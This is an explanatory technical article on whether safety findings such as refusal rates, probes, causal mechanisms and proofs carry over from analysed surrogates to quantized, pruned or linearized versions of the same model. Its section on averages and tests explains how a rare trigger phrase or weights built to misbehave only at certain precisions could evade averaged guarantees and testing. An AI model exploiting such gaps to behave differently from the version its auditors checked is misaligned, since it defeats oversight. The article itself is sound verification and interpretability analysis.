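# Do Safety Findings Transfer Between Different Forward Passes Over the Same Weights?

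## One set of weights, more than one computation

A neural network computes an output from an input using numbers it learned in training, called weights or parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Developers who release a model publish its weights as a file, and people usually call this file the model. But software has to run the file to produce an output, and it can do so in several ways. A company that serves a chatbot may round the weights so that each answer costs less. A researcher studying how the model arrives at its answers may hold some of the arithmetic fixed, or replace parts of it with simpler arithmetic, to make the rest easier to follow. A safety claim that is true of the researcher's version may then be false of the version that people use.

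### From weights to output

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output, using its weights and a fixed list of operations. Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each one. This vector starts the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all previous layers, with no processing of its own. After the last layer, one more multiplication produces a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary,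 and the software converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: the software scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes information from those positions accordingly. The other part, the MLP (short for multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. In the original transformer its formula is

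MLP(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the vector at one position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and b₁ and b₂ are lists of learned constants. Multiplying x by W₁ gives a longer list with one entry for each "neuron"; in the model of Vaswani and colleagues, 512 numbers became 2,048. The function max(0, ·), or ReLU, replaces every negative entry with zero. Multiplying by W₂ then shortens the list to 512 numbers, which the layer adds to the residual stream. One MLP of this size has about 2.1 million weights, and according to Elhage and colleagues, MLPs hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that many newer models add a third table of weights that acts as a gate.

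Everything in the formula except the ReLU is a weighted sum plus a constant. A nonlinearity is a step whose output is not a weighted sum of its inputs. Transformers have three kinds: activation functions such as ReLU, the softmax in attention, and normalization. Softmax turns scores into proportions by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the total. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its own size or spread. Without nonlinearities, extra layers would add nothing, because a chain of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum. But they also make a network hard to analyse. An analyst can read off how much each input contributed to a weighted sum, but after a nonlinearity, each input's contribution depends on all the others. Interpretability researchers therefore often simplify. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, leave normalization out of their equations.

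### Why the weights do not fix the output

A very small MLP can compute three different functions with the same four weights, depending on how its ReLU is treated. It takes one number x and has two neurons, with incoming weights of 1 and −1, outgoing weights of 1, and no biases. With the ReLU, it computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), which is the absolute value of x, so inputs of 3 and −2 give 3 and 2. Without the ReLU, it computes x − x, which is zero for every input. If the ReLU is instead frozen in its state at an input of 3, where it passes the first neuron and blocks the second, the MLP computes x itself. This frozen version matches the original on every positive input, but at −2 it gives −2 instead of 2.

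In real models, a configuration file next to the weights specifies the activation function. Hugging Face, whose software library many people use to run open models, documents this setting as `hidden_act`. A user who tried to load ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, into the serving program vLLM got an error because the configuration file lacked that line. The discussion thread *"hidden_act" required by vLLM for loading the model* records the problem and the fix.

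A missing setting at least stops the program. A wrong one may pass without notice. In March 2024 the makers of the fine-tuning tool Unsloth, Daniel and Michael (2024), in *Fixing All Gemma Bugs*, reported that software was running the weights of Google's Gemma model with the wrong version of GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The documentation of JAX, a library for numerical computing, gives both versions:

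exact: GELU(x) = (x/2) · erfc(−x/√2)

approximate: GELU(x) = (x/2) · (1 + tanh(√(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)))

The function erfc comes from the bell curve, and the tanh version, which Gemma needed, closely approximates it. At x = 1, the exact formula gives 0.8413 and the approximation gives 0.8412. The difference is tiny, but a model applies the function many thousands of times for each token, and only measurement can show how much these differences affect the final output.

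Rounding is another source of difference. Models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Daniel and Michael found that a constant in Gemma, 55.4256, becomes 55.5 in this format. In one implementation, the position numbers 8,190 and 8,191 both became 8,192, so two neighbouring tokens got the same position.

Different weights can also give the same output. TransformerLens, an analysis library, changes some weights when it loads a model, as its *transformer lens.HookedTransformer* page documents. It can subtract the average from the weights that produce the logits. This shifts every logit by the same amount, which the softmax cancels, so the probabilities don't change.

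The deployed computation is the forward pass that produces what users receive, including the precision, software and hardware it runs with. A surrogate is another computation that researchers study in its place, either built from the same weights or fitted to imitate the model.

### What the alternatives share with the deployed model

A computation can keep all of the deployed model's weights and change only the operations. Elhage and colleagues describe one for a transformer that has attention but no MLPs. An analyst runs the model once on a text, records the proportions in which attention mixes the positions, then runs it again with those proportions fixed. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, so the analyst can split the logits into separate contributions. The method does not extend through an MLP, because the activation function is still nonlinear.

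Other alternatives change the stored numbers without further training. Quantization means storing or computing weights or activations with fewer bits, which rounds them. The simplest scheme uses a step size s and replaces each weight w with s · round(w/s). With steps of 0.05, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.25. Practical formats are more elaborate, but they all round. Pruning means setting some weights to zero or removing whole parts of a network. Google designed Gemma 3n, a model for phones and laptops, to allow something similar. It trained the larger version, E4B, together with a smaller working model, E2B, inside it (Sanseviero and Ballantyne, 2025, *Introducing Gemma 3n*). Developers can also extract intermediate sizes by keeping between 8,192 and 16,384 neurons in each MLP and skipping some layers. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* confirms that E4B contains the parameters of E2B, so one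 download holds a range of models.

Even a little retraining makes a surrogate differ more from the original. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) made versions of the language model GPT-2 without the nonlinear part of normalization by replacing the divisor, which normally depends on the input, with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once breaks the model, so they changed one normalization step at a time and trained the model briefly after each change to let the other weights adjust. The resulting model has nearly the same architecture as GPT-2, but its weights have changed, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using such a model as a proxy for the original.

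Researchers can also train new parts to imitate a model's original ones. A transcoder is a network trained to imitate an MLP's output from its input, with only a few of its units active on any given token. *Circuit Tracing*, a paper on following a language model's computation step by step, replaces the MLPs with a transcoder that spans several layers. The result is a replacement model, a copy in which trained, interpretable parts replace some of the original parts and the rest keep their original weights.

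Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Distillation is a useful comparison because the two networks share no weights, so whatever the student has in common with the teacher must have come through those outputs.

This ordering is by shared weights, not by similarity of behaviour. Removing the ReLU from the small MLP above left all four weights unchanged, but its output fell to zero. A well-trained student that shares no weights with its teacher could easily match the teacher's output more closely than that.

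### Transfer, and four kinds of finding

A finding transfers if a claim established on one computation is also true of the other on the inputs that matter. Anyone reporting that a finding transfers needs to state both the claim and the inputs. For example, "a larger input gives a larger output" is true of the frozen MLP for all inputs, but of the original MLP only for positive inputs. Someone who expects only positive inputs can therefore rely on the claim for the original.

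*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on false discoveries in the field, gives a more general version of this thought. It treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate and scores it on a chosen set of questions about the network:

L(e) = average over the questions q of D(the network's answer to q, the surrogate's answer to q)

where e is the surrogate and D measures how far apart two answers are. A low score supports the surrogate for questions of that type. It gives no licence to use the surrogate for others, and safety findings answer questions of at least four types.

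The most familiar kind of safety finding is a rate of behaviour, such as the refusal rate, which is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. A model that declines 95 of 100 harmful requests has a refusal rate of 95%. Because a rate is a total over many inputs, a few changed answers move it only a little, and changes in opposite directions cancel. Two computations can therefore have the same refusal rate but refuse different requests.

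Other findings are that a model internally represents some property, for example "the activations at layer 20 distinguish attempted jailbreaks from ordinary requests". (Activations are the numbers a network computes on the way to its output; a jailbreak is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals.) Researchers usually test for such a representation with a probe, a small classifier that predicts the property from the activations. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes experiments with probes for toxicity, jailbreaking and harmful content. When the computation changes, a probe may fail even though the activations still contain the information, because the old weighted sum no longer picks it out.

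A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a network trained to rewrite activations as a few active features, many of which people can interpret. Researchers can use it to find representations without first listing the properties to look for. They train it on activations from one computation, so its features may also suit another computation less well.

A causal claim about a mechanism goes further, such as the claim that adding a particular direction to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests. A probe cannot establish this, since a network may encode a property and never use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists the fact that probes detect correlations among the field's unsolved difficulties. Causal evidence needs an intervention. A common one is to change the model's behaviour by adding a steering vector, which is a direction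 v, to its activations h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. The causal claim transfers only if the same intervention has the same effect in the other computation, and matching outputs without any intervention do not show that it does.

A claim of absence, such as "the model never gives working instructions for a nerve agent", covers every input, including those nobody has tried. A single counterexample would refute it, so passing a finite set of tests can't prove it. A simplified surrogate is attractive partly because it may be transparent enough for someone to reason about all its inputs at once. But a proof about the surrogate applies to the deployed model only if the two behave the same way on the untested inputs.

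### Where the analysed and the served computation part

Sharkey and colleagues write that interpretability research aims, among other things, to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition and to predict how they will act in new situations. Both aims concern systems in use, but the research mostly happens on a separate installation, where the tools affect what runs. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a trade-off between two such tools, TransformerLens and NNsight. TransformerLens rebuilds each model in its own code, which gives researchers one consistent interface but introduces small numerical mismatches with the original. NNsight avoids the mismatches by running Hugging Face's own implementation. Even with NNsight, a researcher who wants to see the attention proportions has to switch to a slower implementation of attention, because faster ones such as Flash Attention do not expose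 them.

*ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona changes in long coding sessions, documents such a set-up carefully. For the activation readings and steering, it lists the weights (Qwen3-32B), software library, precision (bfloat16), single GPU, layer and four steering strengths. For closed models, whose weights outsiders cannot load, it gives the dates of data collection and warns that providers can update a model without announcing it.

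The difficulty remains when a model's weights are open. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* that 23 of the 29 providers they could see offered DeepSeek-V3/R1 in the last quarter of 2025. Providers of the same model can differ in quantization, safety filters and the length of text they accept, and any of these can change from month to month. Li and colleagues therefore treat each provider's version at a given time as a separate object. They do not assume that a provider runs exactly the released weights, and customers cannot check this directly because they see only the outputs.

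## What similar outputs do and do not guarantee

Developers who round or simplify a model often report how close the modified model's output probabilities are to the original's, usually as a KL divergence. This figure matters for a safety conclusion only if it also limits how much more likely a dangerous reply can become. Standard results in probability theory give such a limit, but it weakens quickly as the text gets longer.

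### From a distance to the probability of an event

A language model usually picks its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. For a given prompt, each computation therefore defines a probability distribution over possible replies. Call the original's distribution P and the deployed model's Q. An event is any set of replies, such as all those that contain working instructions for a weapon. The total variation distance is the largest gap between the two probabilities of any event:

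TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The sum runs over all replies y. The two expressions are equal because the gap is widest for the event that contains exactly the replies that are more likely under P than under Q. Adding any other reply would not widen it. Since P and Q each sum to one, P's excess on those replies equals Q's excess on the rest, so each excess is half the sum.

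Suppose the original model refuses a request 90% of the time, evades it 8% of the time and complies 2% of the time, while the deployed model does so 87%, 8% and 5% of the time. The total variation distance between them is ½ (0.03 + 0 + 0.03) = 0.03, so the probability of any event defined by these three outcomes differs by at most three percentage points.

For long replies, nobody can add up this sum, because there are far too many possible texts. KL divergence is easier to estimate from samples:

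KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln(P(y)/Q(y))

Pinsker's inequality connects the two quantities:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL(P‖Q)/2)

Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, give the same inequality with KL in bits instead of nats, which puts an extra factor of ln 2 under the root. They also list the fact that makes a short proof possible: processing two distributions in the same way never increases the KL between them. Sorting replies into "in A" and "not in A" is one such processing step. It leaves only two numbers, p = P(A) and q = Q(A), and the claim becomes

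p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≥ 2(p − q)²

Both sides are zero when q = p. As q changes, the left side minus the right side changes at the rate (q − p) · (1/(q(1 − q)) − 4). Since q(1 − q) is at most ¼, the second factor is never negative. The difference therefore never shrinks as q moves away from p in either direction, so the left side is always at least as large as the right.

In the example above, the KL divergence is 0.0122 nats. Pinsker's inequality then gives an upper bound of 7.8 percentage points, but the true maximum is 3.

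### Adding up over a text

The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the KL of a whole text is also a sum:

KL(text) = Σ over positions t of the average KL at position t

This is the chain rule, with the average at each position taken over texts that the original model writes. A per-token figure measured on encyclopedia articles does not strictly belong in the formula, because the contexts in those articles differ from those in the model's own replies.

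An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens. Pinsker's inequality then limits the difference in any event's probability to √2.5, or about 1.58, which guarantees nothing because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. For the inequality to guarantee a difference of at most one percentage point for every event, the total must be at most 0.0002 nats, which over 500 tokens is 0.0000004 nats per token.

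| Average KL per token (nats) | Total over 500 tokens (nats) | Largest change Pinsker's inequality allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | no limit |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 50 percentage points |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 16 percentage points |
| 0.00001 | 0.005 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.0000004 | 0.0002 | 1 percentage point |

This problem also arises outside safety research. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) bounds how much two models can differ in how similar each model's replies to the same prompt are to one another. Because the measure compares two independent replies, the KL doubles and the bound becomes √KL. At a fixed KL per token, the bound grows with the square root of the reply's length. It is informative only when the KL over the whole reply is below one nat, and the paper calls it "usually vacuous".

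Reinforcement learning offers a closer comparison to two forward passes. Developers commonly generate replies with fast serving software and compute the updates with a separate training program. The two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text because they use different numerical routines and precisions, and sometimes because one has slightly older weights. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) bounds how far this mismatch can throw off the training objective. For replies of 4,096 tokens with a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 nats at every token, the classical bound on the error is 1,677, although the highest possible reward is 1. The paper's own bounds are much tighter, but the best is still 4.1.

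These bounds are all worst-case limits, so an empty bound does not show that behaviour differs. For example, two computations might choose between two synonyms at each of 500 positions, one with probabilities of 50% and 50%, the other with 57% and 43%. The KL is about 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats in total. Someone who counted the synonyms could tell which computation wrote a text about 94% of the time, so the total variation is large. But if both computations refuse the same requests, their refusal rates are identical. KL counts every difference in wording, whether or not it matters for safety, so developers have to measure refusals to find out whether they have changed.

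### Events that start out rare

A limit of one percentage point is reassuring for a reply that the original gives 2% of the time, but much less so for one with a probability of one in a million, which could rise to slightly over one in a hundred without exceeding the limit. On a service that answers 100 million requests a day, the number of such replies could rise from 100 a day to about a million.

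That calculation uses only the total variation. A developer who knows that the total KL is 0.0002 nats can solve for q in the two-outcome expression above instead of using Pinsker's inequality. If p is one in a million, q can be at most about one in 5,000, which is still 200 times p. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains that Pinsker's inequality is a relaxation of the exact expression, and that the exact expression is significantly tighter for small probabilities. If the total KL is 5 nats, the exact expression allows the event's probability to rise from one in a million to 99%.

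Rare events need a limit on ratios instead of differences. Suppose that for every possible token in every context, the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by at most ε. Over T tokens, the log-ratio of a whole text is then at most Tε. Adding up all the texts in an event gives

e^(−Tε) · P(A) ≤ Q(A) ≤ e^(Tε) · P(A)

With ε = 0.01 and 500 tokens, the factor is e⁵, or about 148, so the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about one in 6,700. An impossible event stays impossible. The same condition keeps the KL below about 0.00005 nats per token, so by Pinsker's inequality no event's probability can change by more than about 11 percentage points.

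The condition is much harder to establish than an average, because it covers tokens that the original almost never produces. Li, Liu and colleagues describe how it can fail in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny numerical difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. In their example, a token has a probability of 0.9 in one program and 0.001 in the other. The ratio for that one token is 900, which is larger than the factor of 148 for the whole text.

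### Averages, tests and untested inputs

Two models can have a small average KL and still differ greatly in one place. Li, Liu and colleagues prove that no function of a text's total KL can cap the KL at its worst token. They consider a context that arises with probability p, where the two models differ by 1 nat, and assume that the models agree everywhere else. The total KL is then p, which approaches zero as the context becomes rarer, while the worst-case KL remains 1 nat.

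For safety, the rare context could be a phrase that appears in one prompt in 10,000. If the two computations differ by 5 nats per reply on those prompts and agree on the rest, the average over all 500-token replies is 0.000001 nats per token. Every guarantee above still holds for prompts drawn at random from the same mixture, but none covers someone who knows the phrase and types it in every time. People have deliberately prepared weights that behave well at one precision and badly at another, so nobody can presume that two precisions of a model are equivalent.

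Testing has a similar limit, since a clean result rules out only disagreement rates above a certain level. If two computations disagree on a fraction r of inputs, the chance of seeing no disagreement in n random tests is about e^(−rn), which falls below 5% only when r is more than about 3/n. *The Integer Alibi* (2026), a study of small numerical differences between routines that run 8-bit models, contains two clean results. In one experiment, 200,000 samples showed no visible difference, which still allows a rate of up to 1.5 in 100,000. A smaller check of about 2,000 numbers also found none, but other measurements in the study put the rate near 5 in a million, so a check of that size would miss the difference about 99% of the time. The paper therefore does not count the smaller check as evidence of agreement.

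By the same arithmetic, if a thousand harmful prompts produce no new failure, the rate of new failures could still be 0.3%. This holds only if the prompts people send later resemble the test prompts, and jailbreak authors look for prompts that don't. Simplified models that match the original in testing can also fail on new kinds of data.

### Proofs that cover every input

Formal verification tries to close this gap by proving a statement about all inputs in a region. For two networks f and f′, the usual statement is that |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the region. *ReluDiff* (2020) introduced a method for closely related networks. The method was needed because the leading tools for single networks struggled to prove that two identical networks were the same.

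The small MLP from the previous section, which computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x), shows why. Suppose a coarser format changes the first incoming weight from 1 to 0.95, and let x range from −1 to 1. A tool that tracks simple ranges bounds each neuron's output in the original network between 0 and 1, so it bounds the network's output between 0 and 2. For the rounded network, the range is 0 to 1.95. Subtracting the second range from the first gives a difference between −1.95 and 2, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that both networks receive the same x.

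Differential verification follows the difference itself through the layers. Write z and z′ for the two networks' values before a layer with weights W and W′. Then

Wz − W′z′ = W(z − z′) + (W − W′)z′

The difference is zero at the input, and only differences in the weights add to it. A ReLU can't enlarge it. In the example, the first neuron's inputs differ by at most 0.05 and the second neuron's don't differ at all, so the outputs differ by at most 0.05, which is the correct maximum. When a bound is too loose to be conclusive, the tool splits the input region into smaller pieces and computes new bounds for each.

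In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) present VeryDiff, a faster tool of this kind. In one test, they compared networks of a few hundred neurons that advise pilots on avoiding collisions with copies from which other researchers had pruned 5% to 30% of the neurons. VeryDiff confirmed that the outputs stay within 0.05 of each other in 150 of 306 cases and found a counterexample in 153, each within two minutes. In half of the cases, then, pruning had changed the output by more than 0.05 somewhere in the region. The largest networks in their experiments recognise handwritten digits and have three layers of 1,024 neurons, or about 2.9 million weights.

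A small numerical difference can change the decision when two answers are nearly tied. Teuber and colleagues found that tracking differences did not help to prove that two networks always choose the same answer. They therefore proposed a weaker property, which requires the networks to agree only where the original's confidence is at least δ. A confidence of 90% means that the top answer's logit exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. If no logit changes by more than 1.09, the top answer stays the same. On networks that classify particle collisions, VeryDiff proved this property in 77 cases, compared with 18 for a leading general-purpose verifier.

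The same reasoning can carry a safety result from a simplified model to the original. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) gives a theorem for pruned networks. Suppose the outputs of the two networks differ by at most τ throughout a region, and the pruned network always scores the correct answer more than 2τ above every other answer there. Then the original also gives the correct answer everywhere in the region, because its score for the correct answer can be at most τ lower and its score for any other answer at most τ higher. This is transfer in the strict sense, but it requires a τ that holds for every input in the region, which an average over test data cannot establish.

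Other tools specialise in particular kinds of compression. *QEBVerif* (2022) bounds the error that quantization causes. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of a proof about the original network when checking its compressed version. This works well after quantization, which leaves most ReLUs in the same on or off state, but less well after pruning. *SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) requires the outputs to be close only on a chosen share of the region, such as 99.99%. Its largest example is an image classifier with five layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 23 million weights, in which 30 input pixels may vary. With 5% of the network pruned, the region it could certify was 20% wider than under a guarantee for every input. However, at 99.99%, one input in 10,000 may fall outside the guarantee, and an attacker may search for such inputs.

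The billions of weights in a language model are only part of the difficulty. Teuber and colleagues showed that proving two ReLU networks always choose the same answer is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. *DiffRNN* (2020), which extended the approach to recurrent networks, had to develop new bounds for steps that multiply two changing quantities, and attention includes such steps too. Li, Song and Li leave transformers to future work. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) mathematically derives error budgets for quantized transformers by adding up the contributions of attention, normalization and the MLP. But a bound on numerical error is not yet a bound on behaviour. *Provable Post-Training Quantization* (2025) proves limits on the error that two quantization methods introduce in each layer,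 and describes guarantees for perplexity or accuracy on actual tasks as an open problem.

Teuber and colleagues note that there is no principled argument that results from the available tools for proving equivalence hold in floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use. They therefore left quantized networks out of their tests. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic applies to a surrogate for the deployed model, even if the two have the same weights.

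### When several explanations fit

Two computations can produce identical outputs in different ways, so an explanation of the first may be wrong about the second. It may also not be the only explanation that fits the first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as a problem of identifiability. The paper calls a question about a network identifiable if exactly one of the permitted explanations has the lowest error on the chosen set of queries. If several incompatible explanations tie, the data give no basis for choosing between them.

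The paper gives a minimal example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two internal components, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. A researcher tests each possible explanation by setting every component outside it to zero. Keeping only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. A preference for the simplest explanation rules out the correct one, which includes both components, and leaves a tie between A alone and B alone.

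After compression, this tie could lead to practical mistakes. If pruning removed A, a researcher who had settled on A as the mechanism would expect the output to be stuck at zero, but B would keep it unchanged. If the output were a refusal, monitoring only A would wrongly suggest that the model no longer refused. If pruning removed B instead, the output would also stay the same, but the model would have lost its backup. Comparing outputs would not reveal either loss.

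More varied queries can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. If the researcher forces A to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input is. The explanation that contains only B predicts an output equal to X, which is wrong when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the explanation with only A in the same way, leaving only the explanation with both components. Adding queries can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in large networks, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates, because backup pathways may operate only in some contexts. Researchers have switched off components that seemed important and seen no change in behaviour because other components compensated.

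The paper takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "active" regions because they had not corrected for the number of statistical tests. An interpretability method can similarly find structure in a network that has learned nothing. The paper describes probes trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the activations of BERT, an older language model. The probes beat random guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable at any layer from those for 100 copies of BERT with random weights. For grammatical categories, only the trained model's middle layers could be distinguished from the random copies.

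A probe that works on random weights is probably reading information already present in the words, so it may well transfer to a quantized model without revealing anything about what the model learned. Comparing the original and quantized models with randomised copies would help to show whether the probe depends on the words alone or on what the model learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that fit the evidence until the evidence singles out one algorithm. This applies even if a network runs one real algorithm that better methods will eventually find, a possibility the paper leaves open. If we have only output data for the two-component network, we should report that either pathway is enough to produce the behaviour.

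## Linear versions of the model's own computation

Removing a network's nonlinear steps and freezing them give different linear versions of it, as the absolute-value MLP showed. Each version can be right for some inputs and far off for others. Take a network with one input and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + 5 · ReLU(x − 10)

At x = 4, the first ReLU passes its input on and the second outputs zero, so y is 4. Deleting both ReLUs changes the formula to x + 5(x − 10) = 6x − 50, which gives −26 at x = 4. Freezing each ReLU in its state at x = 4 instead gives y = x, which matches the network exactly for all inputs from 0 to 10. At x = 12, the frozen version gives 12, but the network gives 22 because its second neuron has switched on.

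| Input | Network | ReLUs deleted | ReLUs frozen at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −68 | −3 |
| 4 | 4 | −26 | 4 |
| 8 | 8 | −2 | 8 |
| 12 | 22 | 22 | 12 |

Deleting the ReLUs gives the right answer above 10 because both neurons pass their inputs through unchanged there. Neither linear formula shows where it stops being correct. An analyst with only the frozen version would conclude that raising the input by 1 always raises the output by 1, but above 10 the same increase raises the output by 6.

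### An exact matrix for one prompt

Elhage and colleagues froze the attention proportions in models without MLPs. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extends the idea to complete language models. In many open models, every nonlinear operation has the form A(x) · x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. For a particular prompt x*, Golden computes each A(x*) and treats it as a constant.

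For normalization, Golden keeps the divisor from the original run:

norm(x) = x / √var(x*)

Activation functions such as GELU and Swish multiply their input by a factor that depends on the input. Swish is x · sigmoid(βx), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Golden fixes the value of the sigmoid and lets the x in front of it vary. The MLPs in Llama 3 multiply two lists of numbers, Swish(Wx) and Zx, and Golden fixes the whole first list. In attention, Golden fixes the mixing proportions, and the vectors being mixed are already weighted sums of the input.

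Only weighted sums now remain. Since the linear layers in these models add no constants, the whole chain collapses into one matrix for each input token:

y* = Σ J⁺ᵢ(x*) · x*ᵢ

Here x*ᵢ is the vector for token i, and y* is the vector from which the model predicts the next token. Golden gets the matrices from standard software for computing derivatives, set to treat the fixed terms as constants. This does not change the forward pass.

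An earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports relative errors of about 10⁻⁶ for Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 in 32-bit arithmetic, and about 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic. Golden later got the error below 10⁻¹³ in 64-bit arithmetic. Since the error shrinks this way as precision increases, it comes from rounding and not from anything the linear formula leaves out.

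The ordinary Jacobian is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input. Multiplying it by the input returns the output only for functions that scale with their input, so that doubling the input doubles the output. ReLU networks without added constants scale in this way, so the ordinary Jacobian is enough for them, as Arcadia Science (2025) explains. Normalization does not scale, because lengthening a vector leaves its normalized version unchanged. The Jacobian times the vector is therefore zero, although the normalized vector is not. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) likewise states that the frozen matrix and the ordinary derivative agree for ReLU, but generally not for GELU, normalization or attention.

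*TensorLens* (Atad, Zimerman and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result by algebra. They divide an activation function's output by its input and treat the ratio, φ(z)/z, as a constant. For GELU, this is the same factor Golden fixes. They then combine all the layers into a single tensor, a four-dimensional table with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. A text of 128 tokens with 2,048 numbers each would need about 69 billion entries, so they condense the table to one score for each pair of tokens.

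Atad and colleagues tested these scores by masking the highest-scoring tokens first and measuring how far the model's final activations moved. On BERT, the better of their two scores reached 0.158, while older ways of combining attention across layers stayed below 0.09. On models that write text from left to right, as chatbots do, their method came first or second, but the researchers call these results less conclusive.

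### Matching an output and predicting a change

GELU multiplies x by a factor that rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. Freezing the factor at 0.841, its value at x = 1, gives the linear function y = 0.841x, which matches GELU exactly at x = 1. At x = 2, it gives 1.68, but GELU gives 1.95 because the factor has risen to 0.977.

The true slope of GELU at x = 1 is 1.083. The growth of x contributes 0.841 of this, and the growth of the factor, which the frozen version omits, contributes 0.242. A straight line with the true slope through the correct point at x = 1 gives 1.92 at x = 2, much closer to the real value.

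The frozen version therefore gives the correct output at x = 1 but understates the effect of a small change in x by 22%. The true slope gives that effect correctly, but multiplying it by the input gives 1.083 instead of the correct output of 0.841. At x = −1, the frozen slope is 0.159 and the true slope is −0.083, so the frozen version predicts that a small increase in x will raise the output when it actually lowers it.

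An auditor who asks which words made a model comply with a harmful request usually wants to know what the model would have done without those words. A frozen matrix can show this only if removing them would leave the gates, attention proportions and divisors roughly the same.

Atad and colleagues do prove a limit on the error at a different input, X + ε:

‖T(X + ε) − F(X + ε)‖ ≤ ‖T‖ · ‖ε‖ + ‖F(X + ε) − F(X)‖

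F is the model and T is the tensor computed at X. The last term is how much the model's own output changes, which is what an analyst would want the tensor to predict. In the two-neuron network, moving from 4 to 12 gives a limit of 8 + 18 = 26, while the actual error is 10. The limit holds because T is exact at X, so it gives little information about how well T describes the model anywhere else.

Golden accepts that the matrix changes greatly even a short distance from the prompt, but argues that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so users can't enter a vector halfway between two words. If every possible prompt has its own exact matrix, that might seem to be enough.

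This defence is fair for explaining a reply that the model has already given, but it fails for prompts that nobody has run, because an analyst has to run the model on a prompt before computing the matrices for it. The matrices for all prompts together are just the original model in another form, and inspecting them would mean going through every prompt. Golden needed about ten seconds to compute the matrices for eight tokens on a model with 3 billion parameters. Even a longer version of the same prompt needs new matrices, since an added token changes those of the tokens before it.

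The fixed vocabulary doesn't help with changes to a prompt either. The smallest change a user can make is to replace, add or remove a token, and even that may be too large for the old matrices to remain useful. The space between tokens also matters in steering experiments, because adding steering vectors creates activations that no prompt would produce.

Matching the output exactly at a single input is also a weak requirement. For any input vector x* and output vector y*, the matrix y*x*ᵀ/‖x*‖² maps x* to y* exactly but contains no information about how the network works. Golden's matrices are derived from the model's weights, but they also depend on which terms Golden chose to fix. Suppose an MLP multiplies 2 by 3. An analyst can fix the 2 and attribute the output of 6 to the 3, or fix the 3 and attribute the output to the 2. The same choice arises at every neuron in Llama's MLPs, and both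 options reproduce the output exactly. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose some of their decompositions for simplicity.

Evidence that a frozen matrix captures something useful has to come from other tests. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Golden found that a few directions account for most of each matrix's effect, and that many of these directions correspond to relevant words such as "bridge" and "most". Golden also took the matrices for "The Golden Gate" from a middle layer and mixed their output into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 then completed "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. This tests the matrices on new inputs, but Golden shows only three examples and calls them pilot results.

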